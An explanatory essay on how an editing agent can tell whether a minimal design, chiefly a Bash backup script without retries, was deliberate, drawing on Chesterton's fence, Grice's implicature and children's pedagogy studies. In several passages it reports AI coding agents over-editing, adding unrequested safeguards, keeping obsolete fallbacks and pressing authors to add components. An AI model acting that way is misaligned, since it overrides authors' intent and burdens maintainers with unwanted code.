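# How AI systems should infer the purpose behind deliberately minimal designs

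## What is a deliberately minimal design, and why is it hard to recognise?

A deliberately minimal design is one that its maker could have added to but had a reason to keep short, bare or rough. For example, a program may do one job and offer no settings, or a short story may stop before its most dramatic event. Such designs are hard to recognise because unfinished, careless or inexpert work can look exactly the same. Anyone who sets out to change a minimal design has to decide whether it was deliberate.

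That decision now often falls to an editing agent, an AI system that changes an existing artifact, such as a program, text, drawing or page layout, on someone's behalf. The author is whoever made the artifact, and may not be the user asking for the edit. An omission is deliberate if the author left something out for a reason, and either thought about including it or would not have wanted it. It is accidental if the author forgot it, did not know of it or ran out of time. A design choice's rationale is the reason for it, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

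### A backup script with no retries

Suppose a small office keeps its records in one folder and copies them every night to a backup disk. A 40-line script does the copying. It runs in Bash, the command language of most Linux machines. Some thirty of the lines set paths, check that the backup disk is attached and keep a log. The rest do the work:

```bash
set -e
dest=/mnt/backup/$(date +%F)
mkdir -p "$dest"
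for f in /srv/records/*; do
    cp $f $dest
done
echo "backup complete"
```

The line `set -e` makes Bash exit the script as soon as a command fails. The next two lines create a folder named after today's date, and the loop tries once to copy each file into it. If the fourth of two hundred files fails to copy, the script stops without copying the remaining 196 or printing "backup complete".

The script also has a bug that stops the backup when it reaches a file called `march accounts.ods`. Because `$f` is unquoted, Bash splits the name at the space, and `cp` looks for two files that do not exist. *Bash Pitfalls*, the Wooledge wiki's list of common mistakes, puts this one second. Double quotes around both names, `cp "$f" "$dest"`, fix it with four extra characters. A user asks an editing agent to make the script handle file names with spaces. On the way to the bug, the agent finds a copying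 loop with no retries and has to decide whether to add some.

On one reading, the script's author wants to notice a failing disk at once. Engineers call this fail-fast design, and there is a decent case for it with disks. Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso followed more than 100,000 drives at Google for *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*. After its first scan error, a fault the drive finds while checking its own surface, a drive was 39 times more likely to fail within 60 days than a drive with no such errors. A failed copy is not quite the same as a scan error, but the same damaged surface can cause both. A script that succeeded on its third try would save the file but hide the warning. Failing fast is still far from foolproof, since more than half of the drives that failed at Google had shown none of the four strongest warning signs.

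On the other reading, the author wrote the script on a Friday afternoon, tested it once and never thought about retries. The backup disk sits on the office network and drops out for a second or two several nights a month, and each time the office loses most of that night's backup. This author would welcome a retry loop.

The same forty lines fit both explanations. The `set -e` is some evidence for the first, since Bash by default continues after an error, but many programmers paste that line at the top of every script. Specialists also disagree about whether to use it. The Wooledge wiki's *Why doesn't set -e do what I expected?* ends with one contributor advising against it and another advising careful use. `set -e` also doesn't settle the question of retries, because a script can try three times and then stop.

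### Brevity, omission and crudeness

"Minimal" covers a few properties that can occur separately. Brevity is doing the job in few words, lines or strokes, as the loop above does by copying a whole folder in three lines. Omission is the absence of a particular thing a reader would expect, and it can occur without brevity, as when a very long novel omits the murder.

A well-known example of omission in prose is Ernest Hemingway's story "Out of Season", which leaves out how the real events behind it ended, with an old man hanging himself. New Ohio Review's *Tell it Cool* (2016) quotes Hemingway's rule that a writer "could omit anything if you knew that you omitted" and if the missing part would strengthen the story. He thought that writers who leave things out from ignorance only make hollow places. So whether an omission is good depends partly on what the writer knew, which is not on the page.

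Crudeness is a low degree of finish, and it is typical of sketches. Miksovsky (2007), in *Bill Buxton's "Sketching User Experiences"*, quotes Buxton's account of what makes a drawing a sketch. By convention, lines that run past their endpoints signal that the drawing is only a sketch. Extra detail distracts, however well drawn it is, and going beyond "good enough" is a fault. Some designers have done the extra work of turning working computer prototypes back into paper drawings, because clients who saw the polished version talked about fonts and colours when the designer wanted to hear about the overall plan. An agent that straightened the lines in such a drawing would make an open idea look settled.

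### Four origins of a bare artifact

The backup script's author may have left out retries on purpose, so that errors show. The script may instead be a draft, with retries to be added once it is clear how the disk behaves. It may be neglected, if everyone in the office knows that it needs retries but nobody has added them. Or the author may not have known that it needed them, having never seen a disk disappear for a second and come back.

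Part of this division follows Fowler's *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009). Technical debt is a programmers' metaphor for design flaws that create extra work later, much as a loan accrues interest. Fowler sorts such debts by whether the team knew it was taking one on and whether doing so was prudent. A team that ships early with a flaw it has thought about takes on deliberate, prudent debt, which is roughly the provisional case. A team ignorant of good practice takes on reckless debt without noticing. Prudent debt can also be inadvertent, as when an excellent team delivers clean, valuable software and realises only afterwards, sometimes after a year of programming, what the design should have been. "Did not know better" therefore covers experts as well as beginners, and tidy code in the rest of the script would not rule it out. A minimal design that someone chose as permanent falls outside Fowler's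 categories because it is not a debt.

A gap in a design is deliberate if someone chose to leave it, and accidental if it came from neglect or ignorance. Drafts are hard to classify because the author left something out on purpose, but only for now. An agent that fills the gap may save the author an hour, or may settle a question the author wanted to keep open. A deliberate gap can also become an accidental one while the text stays the same. For example, someone might sensibly leave retries out of a backup script that writes to a disk inside the machine. If the office later moves its backups to a network drive and nobody updates the script, the retries are now missing through neglect.

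### Minimal designs and minimal edits

A minimal design is different from a minimal edit, which is a small change to an existing artifact. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) study the size of edits in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They plant one or two small bugs in working Python functions, so that they know the smallest correct repair in advance, and measure how much further an AI model's repair goes. They call the excess over-editing. In one example, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks and special handling for missing values, none of which the function's tests required.

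Sixty lines of unrequested checks will usually spoil a minimal design too, so it is easy to treat the size of the edit as the thing to watch. The backup script shows where that goes wrong. Suppose the agent adds the quotation marks and then eight more characters:

```bash
cp "$f" "$dest" || true
```

The edit is very short, but the script now ignores every failed copy and prints "backup complete" even when files are missing from the folder.

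A tidier-looking repair does similar damage. For files in nested folders, the Wooledge wiki recommends the `find` command, which copes with spaces properly, and an agent might well use it to replace the loop:

```bash
find /srv/records -type f -exec cp {} "$dest" \;
```

This replaces three lines with one. But in this form `find` moves on to the next file when a copy fails and can still report success at the end, so `set -e` doesn't stop the script. The shorter script has lost the behaviour that the fail-fast author cared about most. Now suppose the office is giving up Bash and the user wants the whole script in Python. An agent could replace all forty lines and still preserve the design, as long as the new script tries each file once and halts at the first error.

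### Two errors and who pays for them

An editing agent can fill a gap that the author meant, or preserve a gap that the author never meant.

When an AI system fills a deliberate gap, the extra work falls first on whoever maintains the artifact. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a paper on agents that keep reworking sound code when prompted, points out that people can forget a misleading sentence, but someone has to review an unnecessary edit and, once it is merged, maintain it. The open-source maintainer stephantul, in *From Chesterton's fence to Chesterton's gap*, describes receiving well-built, ten-thousand-line contributions that nobody wanted.

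*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this annoyance by having 20 experienced developers rate 800 coding-agent runs, all of which had completed the task. In half of the runs, the agent had also added protection, such as extra checks or backups, that the evidence it had showed to be unnecessary. Developers rated those runs 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale and would have accepted 38% of them without changes, compared with 78% of the others. With the backup script, a retry loop that hid the disk's first bad reads could also harm whoever needs the records months later, after the disk has died.

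When an agent preserves a gap that the designer didn't intend, the user usually suffers repeated small harms. Fowler's metaphor treats these as interest payments, and he allows that they may be too small to bother with in code that people rarely touch. The harm is worse with a nightly backup on an unreliable network, because the office keeps losing copies and a user who has just heard that the script is fixed has less reason to check. The developers' ratings can't be used to decide how to weigh this error against adding unnecessary protection, because Luo and colleagues drew all 800 runs from tasks that didn't need the extra protection.

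### What an editing agent can and cannot see

Most editing agents are built around a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing and code. Developers then put the model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a scoring rule or a judge rewards the better ones. To make the model an agent, developers add software that lets it act. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026; SE is software engineering) describes such systems as language models combined with tools, memory, planning and feedback from the environment. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. To fix the backup script, an agent would open the file, try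 it on a folder containing a name with a space, read the error message, add the quotation marks and run it again.

The agent can see the user's request, any standing instructions from the project's owners, and the files. Often it can also see the version history, which stores every past change with a short message. These sources usually don't include the author's reasons. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for richer change messages, uses the term "Decision Shadow" for what the history loses: the alternatives the author weighed, the constraints, and the reasons for rejecting one approach and taking another. *Rasoi* (2026), a paper on visualising agents' changes, observes that comments in the code often explain what a piece of code does locally but not why it exists.

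A human programmer fills such gaps by asking a colleague. One of the 20 practitioners whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed described doing this and said that "the model has no way to ask". This is a little too strong, since an agent can ask its user. But the user may not be the author, and the author may have left years ago. The agent also has to suspect that there is something to ask about. *PRAXIS* (2026), which proposes a way to give coding agents unwritten project knowledge, argues that when the missing knowledge is tacit, nothing in the agent's surroundings prompts it to investigate further.

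People have long disagreed about whether better documentation would solve this problem. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that program text and documentation had failed to convey some of the most important design ideas, which remained in the programmers' heads. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite view, that design ideas must be recorded, mainly in code, because coding agents remember nothing between sessions. This seems like good advice for anyone writing code. In the backup case, the comment "no retries, a bad disk should stop this" would be enough to explain the design. But Naur's view seems to describe the scripts that agents actually inherit more accurately, especially where something was deliberately left out. Programmers may explain a strange line because they expect questions about it, but few think to comment on a loop they didn't write.

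## Does Chesterton's fence protect things that were never built?

Programmers who warn against changing code before understanding it often cite Chesterton's fence, a rule against removing something until you know why it is there, which comes from an essay by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. An editing agent that finds no retries in the backup script is tempted to add them, and it isn't obvious that the rule applies to additions.

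### What Chesterton argued

The fence appears at the start of "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in G.K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*. The essay defends the family household against reformers who, in Chesterton's view, attack it without asking what it is for. He imagines a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells the first to go away and think, and to come back when he can say what its use is. Only then might the second reformer let him destroy it.

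Chesterton's reasoning starts from the fact that someone built the fence, presumably because they thought it would do somebody good. Until the reformer knows their reason, he can't judge whether it was a good one. If the fence looks entirely pointless, the reformer has most likely overlooked something. The other explanation is that earlier generations were fools, but Chesterton replies that the reformer may then have inherited their folly.

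A reformer who has found out how the fence arose may still remove it after concluding that its purposes were bad, that they have become bad since, or that it no longer serves them. Chesterton thinks Joan of Arc was justified in not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them. He even allows that people might destroy the "family mansion", as long as they don't let it crumble because nobody remembers why it was built.

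In the backup script, `set -e` is a fence. Somebody typed or pasted it, and an agent that wants the script to continue past a bad file should first find out why the line is there. The missing retry loop is different because every script starts out without retries. Chesterton's first step, inferring from a fence that somebody built it, therefore fails. Anyone who wants to extend his rule to missing features needs some other reason to think that a person was involved.

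### Missing features when code is cheap

The maintainer Stéphan Tulkens (stephantul) gave such a reason in June 2026. His "Chesterton's gap" describes people who cross a field, wonder why nobody has built a fence in it, and build one without asking. He grants that these fences are sturdy and may even be useful. But writing code now takes almost no effort, and he has the same tools as the people sending him features. If he hasn't added something to his own project, he probably had a good reason, and anyone curious can ask him.

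This argument is fairly convincing for a project whose owner looks at it every week, but less so for the office's script. When code is easy to write, lack of time can't explain a missing feature, but it's still possible that nobody thought of it. And if the script dates from 2015, how easy code is to write in 2026 is irrelevant unless someone has gone back to the script since. Tulkens says in a footnote that he has ignored maintenance, which he considers a big part of why projects shouldn't accept these contributions. Maintenance may be the better argument, since it alone can justify turning down a feature, however easy the feature was to write.

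There is some evidence of how maintainers receive such additions. On GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, outsiders propose changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers merge or close. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as AI slop. Maintainers merged very few of them. The median one added 33 lines and deleted two, and the monthly number rose from five or fewer in the first half of 2025 to 342 in May 2026. This fits Tulkens's complaint, but Raskin and colleagues also found that most maintainers gave no reason, and that the stated reasons ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked like AI. An unknown share of these contributions must have been bad attempts at something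 the project would have wanted.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sorts 600 rejected pull requests from coding agents by the reason for rejection. Maintainers had called the feature unwanted in only 24 (4%), and some of those comments were about the size of the change. In 228 cases no human had engaged with the proposal, so the project's view of it is unknown. Another 142 duplicated work in a different pull request, which suggests that somebody already wanted to fill those gaps. Accepted features are also evidence against assuming that most gaps are deliberate. In the larger dataset from which the sample was drawn, maintainers merged 81% of the roughly 10,000 feature pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent opened. Some of these may have come from the projects' own developers, so the figure isn't a fair measure of how often maintainers would accept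 an unrequested feature from a stranger.

### Fences that someone took down

Jason Crawford's "Chesterton's Missing Fence", posted in September 2025, deals with a different situation from Tulkens's gap, though the two sound alike. Crawford imagines a reformer who finds a spot where a fence used to stand, blames every current problem on its removal and wants it back. He replies that people took the fence down for a reason. The reformer should first learn what trouble it caused, and might then rebuild it or find that a hedge or a sign would work better.

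Chesterton's logic applies here with almost no adjustment, because taking down a fence is an act and somebody had to decide on it. The act may also leave a record. If the office keeps its script in Git, the usual tool for storing version history, the agent can run this:

```bash
git log -S retry -- backup.sh
```

An agent can search Git history for changes that added or removed the word "retry". If someone added a retry loop in March and deleted it in April, the agent has good evidence that a person who knew about retries decided against them, even if the message on the April change is just "cleanup".

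A commenter on Crawford's post had expected from its title to read about a person who considers fencing an open path and decides not to. The commenter thought this was common in programming. One programmer weighs several designs, builds one and perhaps documents it, but seldom writes down why they rejected the others. A second programmer finds an obviously convenient feature missing and can't believe the first was so silly, not knowing that the first had thought about the feature and rejected it because it would break something.

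A decision not to build a feature deserves as much respect as a decision to remove one, but it may leave no trace. A search of the project's history for "retry" finds nothing whether the developer spent an afternoon deciding against retries or never considered them.

### Objections to extending the rule

Another commenter objected that often the earlier programmer hadn't considered the feature at all. At this person's last workplace, assuming a hidden reason would have been a bad policy, because mostly nobody had thought about it, or the code was old and something better had since come along. This is one person's recollection, but many workplaces are similar.

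The objection does show that not every gap has a rationale, but the author might still not want the gap filled. A maintainer may never have thought about supporting some obscure code editor and still be annoyed to receive 300 lines of settings for it. Likewise, the backup script's author may never have considered retries but, when asked, may say at once that a failing disk should stop the script. Such an omission still counts as deliberate, but there was no past decision for the agent to find, so it has to work out what the author cares about.

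In another comment on Crawford's post, someone objected that removing and adding carry different risks. Removing a fence may destroy an unknown benefit, while leaving a field open destroys nothing. The lack of a fence is also no evidence that there shouldn't be one, and building one needs a good reason whether or not anybody once decided against it. The commenter who described their forgetful workplace added that programmers can try a change and roll it back.

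This is right about fields but only partly right about software, where adding code can remove a behaviour. Adding `|| true` removes the stop on failure, and a retry loop can remove the early warning of a bad disk. Chesterton's original rule covers both cases because the agent is removing something that already exists. Rolling back an addition is also harder than it sounds. After a year, other scripts may depend on the new loop, and whoever wants to delete it won't know its purpose and, under Chesterton's rule, will have to find it out first.

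The most damaging objection is that absences are unlimited in number. The backup script has no retries, but it also has no encryption, progress bar, email alerts or Portuguese translation, and its author can't have had a reason for each. The bug is also an absence, since the script is missing two pairs of quotation marks. An agent that presumed a purpose behind everything missing would have to ask why the author left them out before adding them, which is the only change the user wanted.

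One reply is to limit the presumption to absences that a competent author would probably have noticed. Anyone who copies files to a network disk will probably see a copy fail eventually, but may never think about translating the progress bar into Portuguese. This limit helps, but it relies on a guess about what the author knew, and a beginner may have noticed very little. For most absences, the agent doesn't need the presumption anyway. It should leave out the translation because nobody asked for one. The author's reasons only start to matter when there is a case for changing the code, for example when the user says that backups keep failing or when the agent sees a real danger in the existing code.

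### Uses that nobody intended

A design can come to serve a purpose that no one intended, but the discussion so far assumes that an agent should look for somebody's intention. Suppose the author pasted `set -e` from a web page without knowing what it did. Over the years, the office manager has learned to check the log each morning and call someone when "backup complete" is missing. The early stop now protects the records, though no one meant it to. An agent that traced the line to a careless paste and removed it as unnecessary would do real harm.

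Chesterton's wording leaves room, perhaps by accident, for uses that nobody planned. The reformer in his story has to see the *use* of the fence, which can arise after the fence is built. A few lines later, Chesterton writes about the purposes an institution "was supposed to serve", meaning what its founders intended. The current use and the original purpose are usually the same. When they differ, the agent should give more weight to the current use, because the change would hurt the people who rely on the script today.

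People can come to rely on a gap in the same way. Villagers may start walking to the station across a field that nobody got round to fencing. Perhaps the script's author never thought about retries, but the office has since set up a monitor that raises an alarm if the backup takes longer than ten minutes. Adding retries with long waits between them could set it off every night.

### When agents keep every fence

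So far the worry has been that agents add too freely, but some programmers complain that agents are too respectful of existing code. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, an undated blog post, describes agents that treat all existing code as being there for a reason. For example, a developer adds a feature on Monday and asks an agent to replace it on Tuesday, and the agent writes a fallback to keep Monday's version working. Agents rarely know why a line exists, so they preserve all of the code, and the next agent preserves the fallback too. The code soon has to work around many restrictions that don't matter, and finding out which ones can be removed takes huge effort. The blogger has seen something similar happen more slowly in large organisations with high turnover.

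Such agents follow half of Chesterton's rule, leaving the fence standing without finding out what it is for. As a result, they keep material that the intended edit requires removing. This is a form of deletion avoidance, which researchers have also measured.

An agent can have both faults at once, because keeping an old line and filling a gap both make the code longer. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy encountered the second fault while writing a deliberately minimal program for training language models. In *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, an interview excerpt from October 2025, he recalls leaving out DDP, a standard component that keeps several processors in step during training, and writing his own synchronisation routine. The models kept pushing him to use DDP. They also kept adding try-catch statements, which intercept errors, although he was happy for the code to rely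 on a few assumptions. His replacement for DDP was in the program, so the models had more evidence of his intent than DDP's absence alone.

Models have improved a lot since then, but Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in eight newer ones. In some tasks, the project contained a fact that ruled out a particular failure, such as a type system that rejects invalid input. The agents still guarded against that failure in 30.2% of runs on average, compared with 39.2% when the researchers removed the fact. In other tasks, the user's instructions recorded a decision to accept a risk, which cut unnecessary protection from 54.0% to 19.3%. The tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, the agents seem to have made much better use of a decision they were told about than of a fact they had to apply themselves, and an author's unwritten reason for a gap is harder to use than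 either.

### Code that nobody had a reason to write

*Chesterton's Fence is no more*, a blog post from October 2025, argues that machine-written code has undermined the rule even for things that exist. The blogger found a function that fetches one value from Redis, a database. A wrapper around the call made up to five attempts, waiting 0.05 seconds after the first failure and doubling the wait each time. A few years ago, the blogger would have assumed that a colleague added the wrapper after an outage. But a language model had written it, and the simple call didn't need it.

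Chesterton's argument assumes that building a fence takes effort, and people don't usually make an effort for nothing. If a model produces a retry wrapper by habit, the wrapper's presence is little evidence that anyone wanted it. Tulkens thinks that when code is easy to produce, a missing feature is more likely to have been left out for a reason, but that ease also makes it less likely that an existing feature was added for one. The lack of retries in the backup script may be a small clue. If a model wrote the script, and models tend to add retries unprompted, then perhaps somebody told it not to or deleted them afterwards.

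The blogger proposes relying on tests, small programs that check how the main program behaves, and treating any untested behaviour as unnecessary and safe to remove. That could work for a team that writes tests carefully. It would be dangerous for the office, whose script has no tests, because the rule would allow an agent to delete `set -e`. The rule also gives deliberate omissions little protection. A programmer could test for the absence of retries by swapping in a fake `cp` that fails once, then checking that the script called it once and stopped, but hardly anyone writes a test like that for a 40-line script.

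### Which absences deserve the presumption

An agent should presume that a feature is missing for a reason if the history shows that someone removed it. It should presume the same if the artifact already contains something that the feature would duplicate or defeat, as with Karpathy's synchronisation routine, because the existing part is then the fence. A weaker presumption is fair if a competent author would almost certainly have considered the feature and someone still maintains the artifact and could easily have added it. The agent should expect this weaker presumption to be wrong fairly often, and a plain request from the artifact's owner should be enough to override it.

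The agent shouldn't presume that other absences have a reason. It still shouldn't fill them without being asked, but if the user asks for a progress bar, it can add one without investigating why the script never had one.

The missing retries are an intermediate case. Failed copies are an obvious risk with a network disk, and `set -e` is an existing safeguard that a careless retry loop would defeat. On the other hand, perhaps nobody has opened the script in years. The user asked only about spaces in file names, so the agent can add the quotation marks and leave the loop alone, whether or not it also mentions retries.

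## What can a reader infer from what an author left out?

People often draw conclusions from what a speaker doesn't mention. If a landlord says that a flat has a shower, most callers will assume that it has no bath. An editing agent that finds no retries in the backup script may likewise conclude that the author didn't want any. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why such reasoning usually works in conversation, but his explanation rests on assumptions that may not hold for a script.

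### Grice's cooperative principle

Grice started from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes, he then formulated the cooperative principle, which asks speakers to contribute what the conversation requires at that point, given its accepted purpose. He listed more specific maxims under four headings:

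- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

Speakers often break these maxims, but listeners expect speakers to follow them and use that expectation to infer meaning beyond the literal words. Grice called this extra meaning an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver says they are low on gas and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The person replying doesn't say whether the station is open, but the driver will assume it is, because directions to a closed station would be irrelevant.

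### Why "some" suggests "not all"

Omissions mostly involve the maxim of Quantity. Suppose the office manager asks how last night's backup went and a technician answers, "Some of the files copied." This is literally true even if every file copied, but the manager will conclude that some didn't. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The technician could have said "all of the files copied", which is just as short and would have told the manager more.
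2. A cooperative speaker who believed the stronger sentence would have used it.
3. So the technician doesn't believe that all of the files copied.
4. The technician has read the whole log and would know.
5. So some of the files didn't copy.

Without the fourth step, which is easy to overlook, the manager can conclude only that the technician isn't in a position to say "all". A technician who had read only the first page of the log should also say "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Quantity and Quality often conflict in this way, because a speaker may have to choose between giving less information than the listener wants and claiming something without enough evidence.

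The first step assumes that the technician thought of the stronger sentence. That is a safe assumption with "some" and "all", which every fluent English speaker knows, but much less safe with a retry loop in Bash. To read the script as the manager reads the technician, an agent has to assume that the author knew a copy could fail briefly and then succeed, knew how to write the loop, and had it in mind. The author who wrote the script on a Friday afternoon may have met none of these conditions.

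A speaker's choice of form can also carry meaning, which is a manner implicature. "Ann got the car to stop" suggests that something was odd about the way she did it, whereas "Ann stopped the car" suggests that she used the brakes. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, describe the general pattern: an unusual expression signals an unusual situation. Something similar happens in code. Suppose the copying line in the script had been:

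```bash
cp "$f" "$dest" || exit 1
```

The ending makes Bash stop if the copy fails, which `set -e` already does. An author who asks for the stop twice probably cares about it. The real script has an ordinary `cp`, which suggests only that the author wanted an ordinary copy, since an author who wanted failures to show and an author in a hurry would both write it that way.

### Cancelling an implicature

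A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradicting themselves. The technician can say, "Some of the files copied. In fact, all of them did." By contrast, "All of the files copied, but some didn't" is a contradiction, because the literal meaning of "all" rules out exceptions. Context can also stop an implicature from arising. If the technician had first mentioned reading only half the log, the manager wouldn't have taken "some" to mean "not all".

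Any conclusion an agent draws from a gap is easy to overturn. If the comment "TODO: retry when the disk drops out" appears above a loop without retries, their absence no longer suggests that the author didn't want them. The agent should therefore read the rest of the file before it concludes anything from the loop.

### Putting a number on silence

Grice's account doesn't specify how confident a listener should be. The Rational Speech Act model, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns the same reasoning into probabilities. It describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener. With readers and authors in their places, its three equations are:

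```text
Literal reader:     L₀(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) · P(w)
Author:             S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α · (ln L₀(w | u) − C(u)))
Pragmatic reader:   L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)
```

Here *w* is a possible state of the world and *u* is something the author could write. P(w) is how likely the reader thought *w* was beforehand. T(u, w) is 1 if *u* fits *w* and 0 otherwise. C(u) is the effort of writing *u*, and α is the author's rationality, or how reliably they choose the better option. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader calculates a weight for each possibility, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

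In the backup script example, there are two possible states, "retries wanted" and "retries unwanted", and the reader initially thinks they are equally likely. The author can either write a retry loop or stay silent, which means writing nothing about retries. Silence fits both states, but a retry loop fits only "retries wanted". In this example, α is 1 and the cost term is zero.

The literal reader learns nothing from an omission, so it still assigns each state a probability of 0.50. An explicit retry would make this reader certain that the author wanted retries.

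With these settings, the author gives each option a weight equal to the probability that the literal reader would assign to the truth. An author who doesn't want retries gives silence a weight of 0.5 and the retry loop a weight of 0, and so always stays silent. An author who wants retries gives silence a weight of 0.5 and the loop a weight of 1, and so stays silent one time in three.

The pragmatic reader now sees a script without retries. The weight for "unwanted" is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the weight for "wanted" is 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.167. The probability that the author didn't want retries is therefore 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75, up from 0.50 before the reader saw the script.

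Now suppose that a retry loop is tedious to write, and that this multiplies the weight of the explicit option by 0.25. For an author who wants retries, silence then has a weight of 0.5 and the loop a weight of 0.25, so the author stays silent two times in three. The pragmatic reader's probability for "unwanted" rises only to 0.60.

An author's ignorance can weaken the inference by the same amount. Suppose again that the loop takes no effort to add, but that there is an even chance the author never considered retries. Authors who never considered retries always leave them out, while those who considered and wanted them leave them out a third of the time. On average, an author who would want retries leaves them out two times in three, so the answer is again 0.60.

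| What the reader assumes about the author | How often an author who would want retries leaves them out | Probability that retries are unwanted, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Considered retries, and adding them was free | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Considered retries, but adding them was costly | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| Even chance of never considering them; adding was free | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| Even chance of never considering them; adding was costly | 5/6 | 0.55 |

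An omission is therefore stronger evidence when the author had considered the missing thing and could easily have added it. As with Tulkens's gap, this depends on how easy the addition would have been for the author at the time.

Effort and ignorance affect the inference differently when the author is more rational. If α is 4 and adding retries takes no effort, silence raises the probability that they are unwanted to 0.94, because an author who wants retries will almost always write them. But if there is an even chance that the author never considered retries, the probability can't go above 0.67 however high α is, because half of the authors who would want them still leave them out. For an agent, evidence that this author knew about retries is more useful than general evidence of good workmanship.

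The inference also depends on the starting odds. If the agent initially thinks that only one such author in five would reject retries, then in the simplest version of the model, leaving them out raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.36. The omission is evidence against adding retries, but the author would still probably welcome them.

All these figures depend on the alternatives considered, which whoever builds the model usually chooses by hand. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried having language models suggest the alternatives instead. The language models did this well, though they were better at intuitive judgements than at formal ones, such as how complex an expression is. For the backup script, the calculation needs only the alternatives the author might have had in mind.

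### What children conclude from an incomplete demonstration

Psychologists have tested this reasoning on young children, using toys. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues used a model much like the one above, but with a teacher choosing what to demonstrate instead of a speaker choosing what to say. If a knowledgeable, helpful teacher shows one function of a toy, the learner should infer that it has no others, because the teacher would have shown those too. The learner should infer nothing about the rest of the toy if someone discovers the function by accident.

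Their toy was a board of coloured pipes with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. They tested 85 preschoolers in a science museum. For 25 of them, an experimenter said she would show how her toy worked, pulled a tube to make it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and did it again. Another 20 saw the same demonstration, but the experimenter then stopped, saying she had forgotten to write something down. Another 20 saw her seem to set off the squeak by accident, and the last 20 saw no demonstration. The experimenter then invited every child to play with the toy and figure out how it worked.

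Children who had seen the complete lesson found an average of 0.72 of the three other functions, compared with 1.30 after the interrupted lesson, 1.20 after the accident and 1.15 with no demonstration. They also spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interruption and 38% after the accident. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because those children had seen the same demonstration. The experimenter's excuse gave them another explanation for what she hadn't shown, much as with a cancelled implicature.

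The children who were taught reasoned sensibly but reached a false conclusion because the experimenter had deliberately hidden three functions from them. Teaching doesn't always narrow exploration. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* cites earlier evidence that teachers who ask open-ended questions can pass on knowledge without discouraging it. The children in the museum, by contrast, had heard an adult say that this was how the toy worked, which is close to a claim that the demonstration was complete.

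Hyowon Gweon and colleagues then asked whether children notice when a teacher leaves things out. In their study, published in 2014 and described in MIT News' *The whole truth*, children first discovered everything a toy could do and then watched a puppet teach another puppet about it. Gweon's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Learning in the Social Context*, gives the full figures for an earlier version with 52 children aged six and seven.

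In every case, the puppet demonstrated only a wind-up mechanism. Children who knew that this was the toy's only function rated the puppet's teaching 17.3 out of 20 on average, while children who knew of three more functions rated it 14.0. A puppet that called a toy rabbit a cow scored about 3. The children treated the omission as a fault, but a much smaller one than saying something false.

In a second experiment, Gweon had the puppet show 75 six-year-olds one function of a new toy. Children who had earlier seen the puppet show only one of another toy's four functions spent 13.4 of their first 30 seconds on the part it demonstrated. Children who had seen it show all four functions spent 17.4 seconds, and those whose earlier toy had only one function spent 20.1. Both of the four-function groups knew everything the earlier toy did, but the children who had seen the puppet show all the functions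 trusted its short demonstration of the new toy more. Four-year-olds showed no such pattern.

Children also consider what the teacher knew. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?* (Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon, 2017), 24 preschoolers watched videos of teachers demonstrating a toy with four functions. One teacher had discovered all four but taught only one, a beep. Another had discovered only the beep before the learner walked in, and taught that. The children gave the first teacher 7.8 out of 20 and the second 11.5, although the lessons were the same. *Not by number alone* found that adults make similar allowances across 15 variations of the task.

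Noticing an omission requires thinking of what could have been included, which is a skill in itself. In *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018), four- and five-year-olds rated an incomplete lesson lower only if they had seen a complete one first. Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children have trouble imagining, unprompted, what else the teacher could have shown. They compare this with an earlier finding that four-year-olds shown a picture of a sleeping cat, cow and dog accept the sentence "the cat and the cow are sleeping", but reject "only the cat and the cow are sleeping". Similarly, a programmer who has never seen a retry loop may not think to include one in a backup script.

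### Artifacts that aren't addressed to anyone

The landlord, the technician and the teacher were trying to inform somebody, whereas the backup script's author was mainly giving instructions to a computer and may not have expected anyone to read them.

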